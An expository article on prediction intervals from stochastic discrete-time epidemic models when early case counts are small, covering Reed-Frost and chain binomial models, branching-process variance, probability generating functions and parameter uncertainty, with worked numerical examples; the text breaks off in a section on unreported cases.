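# Interval forecasts from stochastic discrete-time epidemic models when early case counts are small

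## What the models and the intervals are

An interval forecast of an epidemic is a range of future case counts with a probability attached, such as a 95% chance of between 2 and 14 new cases next week. To produce one, a forecaster needs a model that assigns a probability to every count that might occur. Stochastic discrete-time epidemic models do this. "Stochastic" means that the model includes chance, and "discrete-time" means that it moves forward in fixed steps, such as a day, a week, or one round of infection. The range matters most at the start of an outbreak, when there are few cases to base a forecast on and chance can still end the outbreak or make it much larger.

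### States, generations and counts

Most epidemic models sort people into states. In the SIR model, a person is susceptible (able to catch the disease), infected (able to pass it on) or recovered (immune and no longer infectious). Modellers have applied this scheme to childhood diseases such as chickenpox, measles and mumps (Allen, *An Introduction to Stochastic Epidemic Models*). A transition model gives the probabilities of moving between the states from one time step to the next. Gourieroux and Jasiak (2020), in *Analysis of Virus Propagation*, wrote the whole family of SIR-type models as a table of these probabilities, with a row for each state today and a column for each state tomorrow.

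The generation time and the reproduction number, R, determine how fast an outbreak grows or declines. The generation time is the time between one person's infection and the infections that person causes. R is the mean number of people one case infects. *Simulation-based inference of the time-dependent reproduction number* explains that an outbreak grows while R is above 1 and declines while it is below 1. This rule describes averages, so an outbreak with only a handful of cases can die out by chance even when R is well above 1.

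Neither quantity is visible in surveillance data. Lekone and Finkenstädt (2006), in *Statistical Inference in a Stochastic Epidemic SEIR Model with Control Intervention*, point out that investigators rarely record the times of individual events and usually have only daily or weekly counts. According to *Robust estimation of the time-dependent reproduction number*, offices often report weekend cases during the following week, which makes daily counts too low on weekends and too high on weekdays, and weekly totals remove this distortion. *Real-time inference of the end of an outbreak* notes that the public figures for the 2018 Ebola outbreak in Équateur Province, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, were weekly, although they were compiled from daily counts.

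The length of the time step affects the results. Contact tracing of 2009 H1N1 influenza in the Netherlands gave a mean generation time of 2.7 days. Nishiura (2011), in *Real-time forecasting of an epidemic using a discrete time stochastic model*, points out that a weekly count can therefore include more than two generations, so some of the people in it caught the virus from others in the same count. Nash, Bhatt and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the epidemic reproduction number from temporally aggregated incidence data*, address this by reconstructing daily counts from the aggregated ones. Gourieroux and Jasiak point out that applying a daily rule for new infections twice gives a rule of a different form. A formula for daily counts therefore doesn't hold for weekly ones, and the value of R computed from it changes with the time unit.

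### The Reed-Frost model in one household

Lowell Reed and Wade Hampton Frost devised the best-known model of this kind in 1928 for teaching at Johns Hopkins University. Its time step is one generation. People infected in one generation can infect susceptible members of their household only during that generation, and then drop out of the process.

Let $q$ be the probability that a susceptible person escapes infection from one infected person. With $I_t$ infected people in the house, a susceptible person has to escape every one of them, and if those escapes are independent the probability is $q^{I_t}$. The chance of infection is therefore $1-q^{I_t}$, the same for each of the $S_t$ people still susceptible. The number of new infections then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in $S_t$ tosses of a biased coin:

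$$P(I_{t+1}=x)=\binom{S_t}{x}\,(1-q^{I_t})^{x}\,(q^{I_t})^{S_t-x}$$

Whoever catches the disease leaves the susceptible group, so $S_{t+1}=S_t-I_{t+1}$, and the calculation starts again from the new numbers. (Allen writes $p$ for the chance of escape; other authors use $p$ for the chance of infection, which is a common source of confusion.)

Take a household of four, with one person infected, three susceptible, and $q=0.7$. The first step looks like this:

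| New infections | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7³ | 0.343 |
| 1 | 3 × 0.3 × 0.7² | 0.441 |
| 2 | 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 | 0.189 |
| 3 | 0.3³ | 0.027 |

The mean number of new infections is 0.9 and the variance is 0.63. If nobody catches the disease, the outbreak is over. If two people do, the last susceptible person is exposed to both in the next generation and escapes infection with probability 0.7², or 0.49. The probability of a complete course is the product of the probabilities for each generation. Allen lists all eight courses that an outbreak can take in a household of this size. With $q=0.7$, summing their probabilities gives a 34% chance of no further cases and about a 22% chance each of one, two and three.

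In a chain binomial model, the number of new infections at each step is a binomial draw from those still susceptible, with a probability that depends on the current number infected. Reed-Frost is the special case with the escape probability $q^{I_t}$. Lekone and Finkenstädt use a more flexible version for Ebola, with a step of one day. Their infection probability is $1-\exp(-\beta I_t/N)$, where $N$ is the population and $\beta$ is a transmission rate. Two further binomial draws give the number of infected people who develop symptoms that day and the number of infectious people who recover or die, so the generation time can vary from person to person.

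A single infection removes a third of the susceptible people in the household but almost none in a city of a million, so early cases in the city do not compete for people to infect. While that holds, a simpler model called a branching process is adequate. In this model, each case independently produces a random number of new cases. The probability distribution of that number is the offspring distribution, and its mean is R.

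### One path or many

A deterministic model replaces each random draw by its mean, so the same starting numbers always produce the same path. In the household above, it gives 0.9 new infections in the first generation, 0.58 in the second, 0.28 in the third, and about 1.95 over all generations. The stochastic model's path varies from run to run, and a forecaster uses the distribution of those paths.

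In the Reed-Frost household, the average of the random paths is lower than the deterministic path. The mean number of further infections is 1.32, compared with 1.95 in the deterministic version, because a third of the random households have no second generation, whereas in the deterministic version nine tenths of an infected person goes on infecting others. Allen derives the same inequality for a related model in which people become susceptible again after recovery.

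Allen's numerical example of that model has 100 people, two of them infected at the start, and R equal to 2. The deterministic curve climbs to 50 infected and stays there. Of three simulated paths, two end up roughly following the curve and one dies out early. The full distribution has one peak near the curve and another at zero, which holds about a quarter of the probability. A single number summarises such a distribution badly. Lauer, Brown and Reich (2020), in *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health*, warn that the mean may fall between the peaks, so that officials prepare for a medium-sized outbreak when the likely outcomes are very few cases or an epidemic. Timing also varies in the ten simulated epidemics shown in Freiberger's *Stochastic spread* (2024), where five went extinct at once, one ended after about 70 days, and the other four took off at different times.

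A real outbreak gives us only one of these paths. *Intrinsic Randomness in Epidemic Modelling Beyond Statistical Uncertainty* (Penn, Laydon and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a thought experiment. If an epidemic happened again with identical parameters but different random draws of who infects whom, it would take a different course. A fast start may therefore reflect a high R or chance, and a few early counts are seldom enough to tell which.

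### Prediction intervals and confidence intervals

The probabilities that a forecast assigns to every possible future count make up its predictive distribution. A point forecast keeps one number from it. Lauer and colleagues give the example of a dengue forecast in which 25 cases is the most likely count for a given week and yet has a probability of only 10%. A prediction interval keeps a range that should contain the future count with a stated probability. For the next generation in the household, the range from 0 to 2 new infections has a probability of 97.3%, while 0 to 1 has only 78.4%, so a forecaster who wants at least 95% has to report 0 to 2. (Intervals several steps ahead take more work, since many paths lead to the same count.)

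Chatfield (1998), in *Prediction Intervals*, reserves the term "confidence interval" for a range around a fixed but unknown parameter, such as R or $q$. A prediction interval is for a future observation, which he treats as a random variable. Bayesian statisticians call their equivalent of a confidence interval a credible interval. If researchers had followed many thousands of households and knew $q$ to three decimal places, their confidence interval for $q$ would be very narrow, but their prediction interval for the next household would still run from 0 to 2.

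More data can remove parameter uncertainty but not process noise, which is the randomness of transmission itself. Weisstein's reference entry *Prediction Interval* states that a prediction interval should account for both. Usage is loose, though. Chatfield cites a textbook that calls prediction intervals "confidence intervals", and Penn and colleagues write that most frameworks for assessing infectious disease risk consider only parameter uncertainty. A shaded band around a forecast curve that reflects only parameter uncertainty is in effect a confidence interval for the average path, and actual counts will fall outside it more often than a reader who takes it for a prediction interval would expect.

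Coverage is the share of intervals that contain the later observation, which should be about 95 in 100 for 95% intervals. Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events occur. *EpiFlow* (2026), a paper on forecasting disease from wastewater, follows the usual practice of calling a forecaster overconfident when its coverage is below the stated level and underconfident when it is above.

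### Two meanings of "small"

Writers on early epidemics often justify interval forecasts by saying that the numbers are small. "Small" can mean that few people are infected, so chance in transmission matters, or that there are few observation dates, so forecasters know the parameters poorly. Gourieroux and Jasiak use both senses within a few lines of their conclusion. They say that early in an epidemic, treating counts as whole numbers matters because some counts are small, and interval forecasts matter because the number of observations is small.

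To isolate the first sense, suppose the forecaster knows that R is exactly 1.5, and offspring follow a Poisson distribution (the standard distribution for counts of independent events, with variance equal to the mean). Four cases then produce six new ones on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4, or 41% of the mean. A thousand cases produce 1,500 on average, with a standard deviation of 39, which is under 3% of the mean. The chance that the outbreak persists also rises quickly with the number of initial cases. Allen calculates 58% for one case and 83% for two, and the same formula gives more than 99.9% for ten.

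The second sense is a problem of estimation. Chatfield reports that, for time series in general, the effect of parameter uncertainty on coverage is inversely proportional to the number of observations, and that it could matter in series with fewer than about 50, especially when the model has many parameters and the forecast horizon is long. That threshold is a rule of thumb from other fields, but 50 weekly counts take almost a year to collect, and an outbreak may end long before then.

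An outbreak's daily counts can be small even when its total is not. Lekone and Finkenstädt analysed 291 Ebola cases from the Democratic Republic of Congo in 1995. The daily series runs for 138 days, from 1 March to 16 July, and averages about two cases a day, with many zeros. They first tested their method on a simulated outbreak of 297 cases, and estimated R at 1.33, with a standard deviation of 0.115, against a true value of 1.4. The method therefore estimated R fairly well even though each day's count was still largely due to chance.

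*Time Varying Markov Process with Partially Observed Aggregate Data* (Gourieroux and Jasiak, 2020) simulates the reverse case, in an epidemic loosely modelled on France. In a population of 60 million, about 60 newly detected infections a day at the start become 1,500 new infections a day roughly a month later. Chance in transmission barely changes totals of that size from one day to the next. But the model has 13 parameters, and the observer sees only two series, detected infections and deaths. Under the paper's counting rule, the number of series times the number of dates must at least equal the number of parameters. Four weeks of weekly totals would supply only eight numbers, too few for 13 parameters however many people were ill.

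The two senses overlap because small counts carry little information. A hundred days of zeros and ones may determine R less precisely than five weeks with thousands of cases. Even with thousands of cases, though, a short series leaves unclear whether R is changing and how to divide the observed growth among several parameters.

Which theory applies also depends on this distinction. Gourieroux and Jasiak derive their estimation results for a fixed number of dates and a population that grows without limit, which suits a short series with many infected people. Their results do not suit three cases in a large city, because their method treats the observed share of infected people as approximately normal, and a count as small as three is far from normally distributed however large the population is. The infection probability in their model also depends on the theoretical share infected rather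 than the actual number, so new infections can continue after the last infected person has recovered. In the Reed-Frost model, the escape probability is $q^0=1$ when no one is infected, so the outbreak stops.

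## How transition probabilities become a prediction interval

To turn a transition model into a prediction interval, a forecaster calculates the probability of every possible future count, then cuts off at most 2.5% of the probability at each end. We assume for now that the forecaster knows every parameter, including R, so the only uncertainty is chance in transmission. In an outbreak, each person's risk depends on what happens to everyone else, which makes the calculation harder than it would be if the risks were independent. This dependence makes a large difference when there are only a handful of cases.

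### From individual histories to a range

Gourieroux and Jasiak build their model from individual histories. A history is the list of states that one person occupies from day to day. On any given day all $N$ people have the same probabilities of being susceptible, infected or recovered, and the vector $p(t)$ holds these three numbers. Everyone starts out susceptible. Each person then moves between states independently of the others, according to a transition matrix. For the SIR model the matrix is

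$$\Pi=\begin{pmatrix}1-\pi & \pi & 0\\ 0 & 1-r & r\\ 0 & 0 & 1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \pi=a+b\,p_I(t-1)$$

where $r$ is the daily probability of recovery and $p_I$ is the probability of being infected. The constant $a$ covers infection from outside the population, for example through travel. It can't be zero here, because when everyone is susceptible there is nobody inside the population to catch the disease from.

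The probabilities for the next day follow by adding up the ways of reaching each state:

$$p(t)=\Pi[p(t-1)]'\,p(t-1)$$

With the paper's illustrative values ($a=0.005$, $b=0.85$, $r=0.5$), the first three days look like this:

| Day | Infection probability | Susceptible | Infected | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0093 | 0.9858 | 0.0117 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | 0.0149 | 0.9711 | 0.0206 | 0.0084 |

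Someone infected on day 2 either was susceptible on day 1 and caught the disease (0.995 × 0.00925) or was already infected and hadn't recovered (0.005 × 0.5). The probability of being infected on day 2 is the sum of these two products, 0.0117.

For the start of an epidemic, the paper also gives a first-order approximation that holds the transition matrix at its initial value. The infection probability then stays at $a$, which removes contagion and lowers the share infected on day 3 from 2.1% to 0.9%. A second-order approximation includes contagion.

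Because the histories are independent, the number of infected people is binomial, with mean $Np$ and variance $Np(1-p)$. For large $N$ the distribution is close to normal, so a 95% interval is the mean plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations. In a town of 1,000, the mean on day 3 is 20.6 and the standard deviation is 4.5, so the interval is 12 to 29 people. In a city of a million, it is roughly 20,300 to 20,900.

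Counts on different days are related, because people tend to stay infected for a while. Write $f_j(t)$ for the observed share of people in state $j$. The covariance between two such shares, $h$ days apart, is

$$\mathrm{Cov}[f_j(t),f_k(t-h)]=\frac{1}{N}\Big\{p_k(t-h)\,P(j\text{ at }t\mid k\text{ at }t-h)-p_j(t)\,p_k(t-h)\Big\}$$

Gourieroux and Jasiak derive this formula in the companion paper, where they apply the model to French data. They use indicators that equal 1 when a person is in a given state and 0 otherwise. The product of two indicators is 1 only if the person was in state $k$ on the earlier date and is in state $j$ on the later one. Subtracting the product of the two means from the mean of this product gives the covariance for one person, and averaging over $N$ independent people divides it by $N$. Setting $h=0$ and $j=k$ gives the binomial variance.

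### Fitting the model, and the case for intervals

Gourieroux and Jasiak recommend estimating $a$, $b$ and $r$ with an extended Kalman filter. For each day, this algorithm forecasts the probabilities with the recursion, compares them with the observed shares, and moves its estimate part of the way towards the data. It moves the estimate further when the forecast is uncertain and the data are precise. "Extended" means that the algorithm replaces the curved recursion with a straight-line approximation at each step.

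The standard filter requires the gaps between $f(t)$ and $p(t)$ to be uncorrelated from one day to the next, but the covariance formula shows that they are correlated. In the French estimates, a person who is infected but undetected has a 90% chance of being in the same state a day later. If the number of such people is above its expected value today by chance, most of the excess will still be there tomorrow. Gourieroux and Jasiak ignore this correlation so that they can use the filter. Their estimates still converge on the true values as $N$ grows, but are less precise than they could be. Treating correlated days as independent evidence also tends to make the estimates look more certain than they are.

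Gourieroux and Jasiak argue for interval forecasts because early data are scarce and poor, and the quantity people want to know, such as the date of the peak, lies far beyond the last data point. They therefore expect wide intervals and advise caution in reading them. They also recommend updating the forecast with every new count, since each early count carries a lot of information. But their own projection for France, in the companion paper, is a single curve with no interval. It uses 22 days of data, ending on 6 April 2020, and projects a peak of more than 300,000 undetected infections after about 98 days.

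### Why a daily model does not fit weekly data

The change of form between daily and weekly rules can distort R badly. Gourieroux and Jasiak use the example of a two-state model in which people become susceptible again after recovery:

$$p_I(t)=\beta\,p_I(t-1)\,[1-p_I(t-1)]+(1-\gamma)\,p_I(t-1)$$

The rule is quadratic in yesterday's value, but two daily steps together give a polynomial of degree four.

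Take $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.1$ per day, which makes the reproduction number $\beta/\gamma$ equal to 3. While few people are infected, their number grows by a factor of 1.2 a day, or 3.58 a week. Someone who fits the same formula directly to weekly data needs a weekly $\gamma$ of $1-0.9^7=0.52$, the chance of recovering within a week, and a weekly $\beta$ of 3.10 to match the growth. The ratio is now almost 6. The disease and the data are the same, and the estimated reproduction number has doubled. (The weekly formula can even return a share of infected people above 100%.)

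The remedy is to keep the daily transition matrix and apply it seven times between weekly observations, so the weekly transition matrix is the product of seven daily matrices.

### How chance compounds when cases infect other people

The assumption that the histories are independent is weak when counts are small. Gourieroux and Jasiak base the risk of infection on the expected rather than the actual share of infected people so that the transition probabilities don't depend on population size. The two shares are nearly equal in a large population.

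In a town of 1,000, the actual number of cases may not be close to the average. In the example above, an average of five people are infected on day 1. The model uses an infection probability of 0.925% for the next day however many people are actually infected, so even if chance produces ten infections on day 1, the expected number of new infections is still about nine. If the probability depended on the actual number of cases, it would be 1.35%, and the expected number would be about 13.

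The variance $Np(1-p)$ is therefore smaller than the mean $Np$. But Penn and colleagues prove that in a branching process the variance of the number infected exceeds the mean, even if the offspring distribution is Poisson and every parameter is known. Their proof assumes a mild condition on how far the epidemic can spread.

A short formula shows why. Let $Z_g$ be the number of cases in generation $g$, and let each case infect a random number of people with mean $R$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Then

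$$E(Z_{g+1})=R\,E(Z_g),\qquad \mathrm{Var}(Z_{g+1})=\sigma^2E(Z_g)+R^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Z_g)$$

The $\sigma^2$ term is the variance added by chance from the people infected in this generation. The other term is the variance already present, multiplied by $R^2$ through transmission. *Gaussian approximations for fast Bayesian inference of partially observed branching processes* (Lewis, Parrella and colleagues, 2025) derives the same two terms in matrix form for several types of people, such as exposed and infectious.

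A branching process that starts with 3 cases, with $R=2$ and Poisson offspring (so $\sigma^2=2$), has a mean of 6 and a variance of 6 after one generation. After two, the mean is 12 and the variance is $2\times6+4\times6=36$. After three, the mean is 24 and the variance is $2\times12+4\times36=168$, which gives a standard deviation of 13. If cases occurred independently with the same mean, the variance would be about 24 and the standard deviation 4.9.

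Inherited uncertainty accounts for 144 of the 168. Penn and colleagues find the same shift in a simulated epidemic with two waves. The randomness of individual infections dominates at first, and uncertainty inherited from earlier infections dominates later. The second wave is smaller than the first on average but has a larger variance.

Starting with more cases reduces the uncertainty relative to the mean, but the independence formula still understates it. From 300 cases, the mean after three generations is 2,400 and the standard deviation is 130, or 5% of the mean. The independence formula gives a standard deviation of 49, so the correct figure is 2.6 times as large, as it was with 3 cases.

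### How long the branching process remains a good approximation

A branching process assumes that the supply of susceptible people never runs out. Boudreau and St-Onge (2026), in *Probability generating functions for epidemiological time series*, show how this process arises from a chain binomial model. If $I$ infectious people each make an average of $\beta$ infectious contacts per step in a population of $N$, the number of new infections is binomial, with an infection probability close to $\beta I/N$ when $N$ is large. This distribution is approximately Poisson with mean $\beta I$, and a Poisson count with that mean is the sum of $I$ independent Poisson counts with mean $\beta$. Each case can therefore have its own independent number of offspring, as in a branching process.

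The population doesn't have to be very large for the branching process to approximate a single step well. If 3 cases each infect any given person with probability 2/1,000, the number of new infections among 1,000 susceptible people has mean 5.99 and variance 5.95, both close to the Poisson value of 6. Among 20 susceptible people, with the probability raised to 2/20, the Poisson value is still 6, but the mean is 5.4 and the variance 4.0. The gap is larger because more than one case often transmits to the same person, and the branching process would count that person more than once.

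Over many steps, such collisions begin to matter when the number of people infected passes roughly $\sqrt N$, which is 1,000 in a city of a million. The birthday problem works the same way, with two people in a fairly small group likely to share a birthday. Boudreau and St-Onge simulated an epidemic in a population modelled on California, with about 100 initial cases and R equal to 1.5. The average number of infectious people passed $\sqrt N$ on day 38, but the averages from the branching process and the chain binomial simulations didn't differ by 5% until day 91, so the $\sqrt N$ rule is cautious.

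Behaviour may change much sooner than that. Boudreau, Thompson and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity analysis of epidemic forecasting and spreading on networks*, note that a standard branching process assumes the population doesn't react to the epidemic, the supply of susceptible people never shrinks, and the pathogen doesn't mutate.

### One generation ahead

With 3 current cases and $R=2$, the number of cases in the next generation is Poisson with mean 6. The lower and upper limits of a central 95% interval are the smallest counts whose cumulative probabilities reach 2.5% and 97.5%, respectively.

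| Count | Probability of this count or fewer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 0.062 |
| 10 | 0.957 |
| 11 | 0.980 |

The interval is 2 to 11. It holds 96.3% of the probability, because whole numbers rarely allow exactly 95%.

A normal approximation gets less accurate as the mean gets smaller. Two cases with $R=1.5$ produce a Poisson count with mean 3 and standard deviation 1.73. The normal 95% interval is −0.4 to 6.4, while the exact interval is 0 to 7. A forecaster can replace the negative limit with zero, but the upper limit is still too low, because the chance of more than 6 cases is 3.4% and a central 95% interval allows at most 2.5% above its upper limit. The error arises because the normal curve is symmetrical and the Poisson distribution has a longer tail on the right.

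Lewis and colleagues give the same two reasons for distrusting a normal approximation at low counts: it matches only the mean and variance, and it can put substantial probability below zero. They tested its effect on estimates of R using 25 days of simulated data from outbreaks that began with 6 exposed people. The approximation biased the estimate downwards when the true R was 1.12 and counts stayed low, but caused very little bias when the true R was 4.67 and counts soon became large. The approximation is attractive because it is fast. For the slow outbreak, it took 1.3 seconds, compared with 166 seconds for a simulation-based method.

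They therefore propose a hybrid, which simulates while any estimated count is below a threshold (10 in their test) and otherwise uses the normal approximation. They chose the threshold rather than deriving it, and raising it improves accuracy but increases computing time.

### Two generations ahead

After one generation the number of cases is itself uncertain, so the forecaster has to consider every value it could take. For each one, multiply its probability by the probability of the final count given that value, and add the products:

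$$P(Z_2=y)=\sum_x P(Z_1=x)\,P(Z_2=y\mid Z_1=x)$$

For exactly 12 cases in the second generation, the main contributions are these:

| Cases in generation 1 | Probability | Chance that they infect 12 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.134 | 0.048 | 0.006 |
| 5 | 0.161 | 0.095 | 0.015 |
| 6 | 0.161 | 0.114 | 0.018 |
| 7 | 0.138 | 0.098 | 0.014 |
| 8 | 0.103 | 0.066 | 0.007 |
| All others | 0.304 | | 0.005 |

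The products add up to 0.065. Repeating the sum for every possible count gives a 95% interval of 2 to 25.

A Poisson distribution with the same mean of 12, which is close to what the independence formula implies, gives 6 to 19. That range contains the second-generation count only 75% of the time. The lower limit of the model's interval is the same as for the first generation, although the expected number of cases has doubled, because a small first generation leaves few people to infect the second. There is a 0.6% chance that the second generation has no cases.

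### Three ways to look further ahead

Direct summation extends to any number of steps if the forecaster uses each computed distribution as the starting point for the next sum. This is quick with one type of case. If the calculation stops at 200 cases, each step takes about 40,000 multiplications. Each additional type multiplies the size of the table. Boudreau and St-Onge use a model with ten types, latent and infectious people in each of five age groups. A table with 100 possible counts for each type would have $10^{20}$ entries. An exact table is feasible only for small populations, as Lewis and colleagues note, because its size has to grow with the epidemic.

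Simulation can produce the interval without the table. The computer draws the first generation at random, uses it to draw the second, and so on, then repeats the whole sequence thousands of times. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the simulated counts. The program can include almost any complication, such as limited household contacts or a change of policy halfway through.

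Simulation introduces sampling error. With 1,000 runs, the estimated probability in a 2.5% tail has a standard error of about half a percentage point. In the two-generation example, some batches of 1,000 runs would give an upper limit of 24 or 26 instead of 25. Simulation also takes more computation as the number of cases increases, which makes long forecasts of growing epidemics slow.

A probability generating function replaces both the table and the random draws by a single formula. It stores a distribution as the coefficients of a power series. If a case infects $i$ people with probability $p_i$, the function is

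$$\mu(x)=p_0+p_1x+p_2x^2+\dots$$

For a Poisson distribution it simplifies to $\mu(x)=e^{R(x-1)}$. The variable $x$ has no epidemiological meaning, and its powers only keep track of the counts.

The usefulness of these functions comes from two rules. Adding independent counts multiplies their functions. And when each member of one generation independently produces the next, the function for the later generation comes from putting one function inside the other. Miller (2018), in *A primer on the use of probability generating functions*, shows that the cases in generation $g$ have the function obtained by applying $\mu$ to itself $g$ times. Starting from 3 cases, three generations give

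$$F(x)=\big[\mu(\mu(\mu(x)))\big]^3$$

To get the probabilities back out, evaluate $F$ at $M$ equally spaced points on the unit circle in the complex plane and take a weighted average:

$$P(n)\approx\frac1M\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}F\big(e^{2\pi i m/M}\big)\,e^{-2\pi i mn/M}$$

The terms in other powers of $x$ cancel around the circle and leave the coefficient of $x^n$, except for terms whose exponents differ from $n$ by a multiple of $M$. $M$ therefore has to exceed any count with a noticeable probability, and 256 points are more than enough in the example. Miller compared the method with 500,000 simulated outbreaks and found excellent agreement, except when the simulated population was small (most clearly at 100 people). The formula also gave probabilities as small as $10^{-12}$, which are too small to estimate from that many simulations.

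The 95% intervals for the first three generations from 3 cases are:

| Generation | Mean | Branching process | Poisson with the same mean | Chance that the Poisson interval contains the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 2 to 11 | 2 to 11 | 96% |
| 2 | 12 | 2 to 25 | 6 to 19 | 75% |
| 3 | 24 | 3 to 53 | 15 to 34 | 55% |

The two methods agree one generation ahead, so a forecaster who checks only next-generation forecasts won't notice the error. By the third generation, the interval that ignores compounding contains the actual count only slightly more than half the time. A normal approximation with the correct variance of 168 gives a better interval, −1 to 49, but about 4% of the probability still lies above its upper limit.

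A different offspring distribution changes only $\mu$. Boudreau and colleagues use the negative binomial, a common choice for diseases in which a few people cause most infections. Its generating function is $\mu(x)=[1+R(1-x)/k]^{-k}$, where a small $k$ means that the number of people each case infects varies widely. With $R=2$ and $k=0.5$, the offspring variance is 10 instead of 2, and the variance after three generations rises from 168 to 840.

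### Weekly counts when many cases go unreported

Surveillance data don't arrive by generation. Boudreau and St-Onge therefore run the process in calendar time. In their simplest model, an infectious person recovers on a given day with probability $\mu_r$ and infects a Poisson number of others with mean $\beta$. The function for one such person's contribution to the next day is

$$G(x)=[\mu_r+(1-\mu_r)x]\;e^{\beta(x-1)}$$

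The bracket covers the person, who either recovers or remains infectious, and the exponential covers the people newly infected.

Weekly reports need a second kind of variable, $y_w$, which counts reported cases in week $w$. If the health system detects each new case with probability $q$, the case contributes

$$(1-q)+q\,y_w$$

A missed case contributes a factor of 1 and leaves the count unchanged, while a reported case raises the power of $y_w$ by one. The calculation tracks new cases separately from existing ones and resets the tally of new cases every day, so a person who is ill for several days appears in the data only once. After the last day of the last week, setting every variable except the $y_w$ to 1 sums over the unobserved quantities and leaves the joint distribution of the weekly reports. The model still runs in daily steps, so its parameters don't depend on how the health office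 groups its data.

Suppose partial reporting is the only complication, and each infection is reported with probability 0.2. Starting from 3 cases with $R=2$, replacing $x$ by $0.8+0.2y$ in the generating function for the first generation gives $e^{1.2(y-1)}$, so the number of reported cases is Poisson with mean 1.2. The interval for reported cases is 0 to 4, and the interval for actual infections is still 2 to 11.

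The joint distribution matters because last week's report helps predict this week's. A forecaster who has seen four weekly counts wants the probabilities for weeks five and six given those four. An exact table over six weeks would again be too large, so Boudreau and St-Onge compute only the means, variances and covariances, by differentiating the logarithm of the generating function. They then choose a standard distribution that matches them. Their main choice is a lognormal distribution shifted left by 10 so that it can handle weeks with no cases.

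This last step is less exact than the earlier ones. For a single Poisson count with mean 3, the shifted lognormal gives an interval of −0.1 to 6.7. This is closer than the normal interval to the exact interval of 0 to 7, but its lower limit is still below zero.

Boudreau and St-Onge tested the forecasts on 1,000 simulated epidemics with about 100 initial cases, an R of 1.5 and 20% of cases reported. They used the first 28 days of counts to forecast the next 14. Coverage matched the stated probability at levels from 5% to 95% for both daily and weekly data, and a normal distribution worked about as well as the lognormal. The simulated epidemics came from the chain binomial version of the same model, and the forecast formula in this test has no term for uncertainty about R. The approximations therefore lose little accuracy when the model is right and the initial cluster is fairly large, but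 an outbreak of three cases would be a harder test.

Estimating R was more sensitive to low counts. Estimates from daily data were less reliable than those from weekly totals, partly because the smooth curves represent small whole numbers poorly. Boudreau and St-Onge suggest grouping the data over longer periods or finding a better way to extract the probabilities. Their method took 0.3 seconds to estimate R from one simulated series, compared with 3.5 minutes for a standard simulation-based method.

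They also applied the approach to influenza hospital admissions in the United States, this time estimating R and the size of the initial cluster. For California, they used data up to 30 November 2024 to forecast the four weeks to 28 December, and all four observed values fell inside the 98% intervals. Four weeks in one state are weak evidence, and results elsewhere were mixed. The forecasts for Nevada and Texas were reasonably good, but those for Indiana and Maine missed the start of the seasonal rise, and the intervals across the additional states were generally too narrow. The model did not include seasons or changes in behaviour, so even correctly computed intervals left out the uncertainty from both.

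## Sources of uncertainty when few cases have been seen

The intervals so far assume that the forecaster knows R. In a real outbreak, the forecaster has to estimate R from the same few cases that the forecast starts from, and the health office may miss some of the cases it predicts. The interval therefore has to allow for parameter uncertainty and observation noise (random variation in which cases the office records) as well as process noise.

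### An outbreak of 2, 3 and 6 cases

Suppose the first three generations of an outbreak have 2, 3 and 6 cases. The 5 people in the first two generations infected 9 others, so the estimate of R is 9/5, or 1.8. (The latest 6 cases haven't had time to infect anyone.) Němcová, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, study the version of this ratio that most software applies to daily or weekly counts, with a weighted sum of earlier counts in the denominator. If new cases follow a Poisson distribution, the standard error of the estimate is

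$$\mathrm{se}(\hat R)=\frac{\hat R}{\sqrt{\text{total new cases}}}=\frac{1.8}{\sqrt 9}=0.6$$

If 5 people caused 9 infections, the estimate of R is 1.8. A Poisson count of 9 has a standard deviation of about 3, so the standard error of R is about 3/5, or 0.6. A rough 95% confidence interval for R therefore runs from 0.6 to 3.0. Because this interval includes 1, the data are too few to show whether the outbreak is growing.

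The 6 current cases should produce 6 × 1.8 = 10.8 new ones on average. A plug-in forecast treats 1.8 as the true value of R, so its variance is 10.8 and its standard deviation is 3.3. If R is really 2.4, the average is 14.4, which is 3.6 cases higher. A standard error of 0.6 in R therefore adds 3.6², or 13.0, to the variance, which raises the total to 23.8 and the standard deviation to 4.9.

For $I$ current cases and an offspring distribution with variance $\sigma^2$, the calculation is

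$$\mathrm{Var}=\underbrace{I\sigma^2}_{\text{process noise}}+\underbrace{I^2\,\mathrm{se}(\hat R)^2}_{\text{parameter uncertainty}}$$

Calculating an interval also requires the shape of the distribution. The Bayesian method in *Emergence of the reproduction matrix in epidemic forecasting* gives R a gamma distribution, updates it with the observed counts, and uses the result in the forecast. With a very weak prior, the updated distribution for this outbreak has a mean of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.6, the same values as before. Averaging the Poisson forecasts over it gives a negative binomial distribution with a 95% interval of 3 to 22 cases. The plug-in interval of 5 to 18 cases contains only 85% of the probability under this negative binomial distribution.

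With ten times as many cases in every generation, the forecast becomes much more precise relative to its mean:

| | 2, 3 and 6 cases | 20, 30 and 60 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of R | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Standard error | 0.6 | 0.19 |
| Mean of next generation | 10.8 | 108 |
| Variance from process noise | 10.8 | 108 |
| Variance from parameter uncertainty | 13.0 | 130 |
| Standard deviation | 4.9 | 15.4 |
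| Standard deviation as a share of the mean | 45% | 14% |

Parameter uncertainty makes up 55% of the variance in both columns. The larger outbreak gives a better estimate of R, but any remaining error is multiplied by 60 current cases instead of 6. Ignoring parameter uncertainty therefore makes the interval too narrow by the same proportion at either size.

The relative size of process noise and parameter uncertainty depends on how the current number of cases compares with the amount of data used to estimate R. If 6 people are infected now and the forecaster has observed 90 earlier infections, parameter uncertainty adds only 1.3 to a process variance of 10.8. If 600 people are infected and the forecaster uses the same estimate of R, taken from a smaller outbreak elsewhere, process noise contributes a variance of 1,080 and parameter uncertainty almost 13,000.

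### Cases that the health office misses

Suppose investigators traced every case so far, but tracing then stops and each new case has a probability $q$ of reaching the official count. The variance of that count has three parts:

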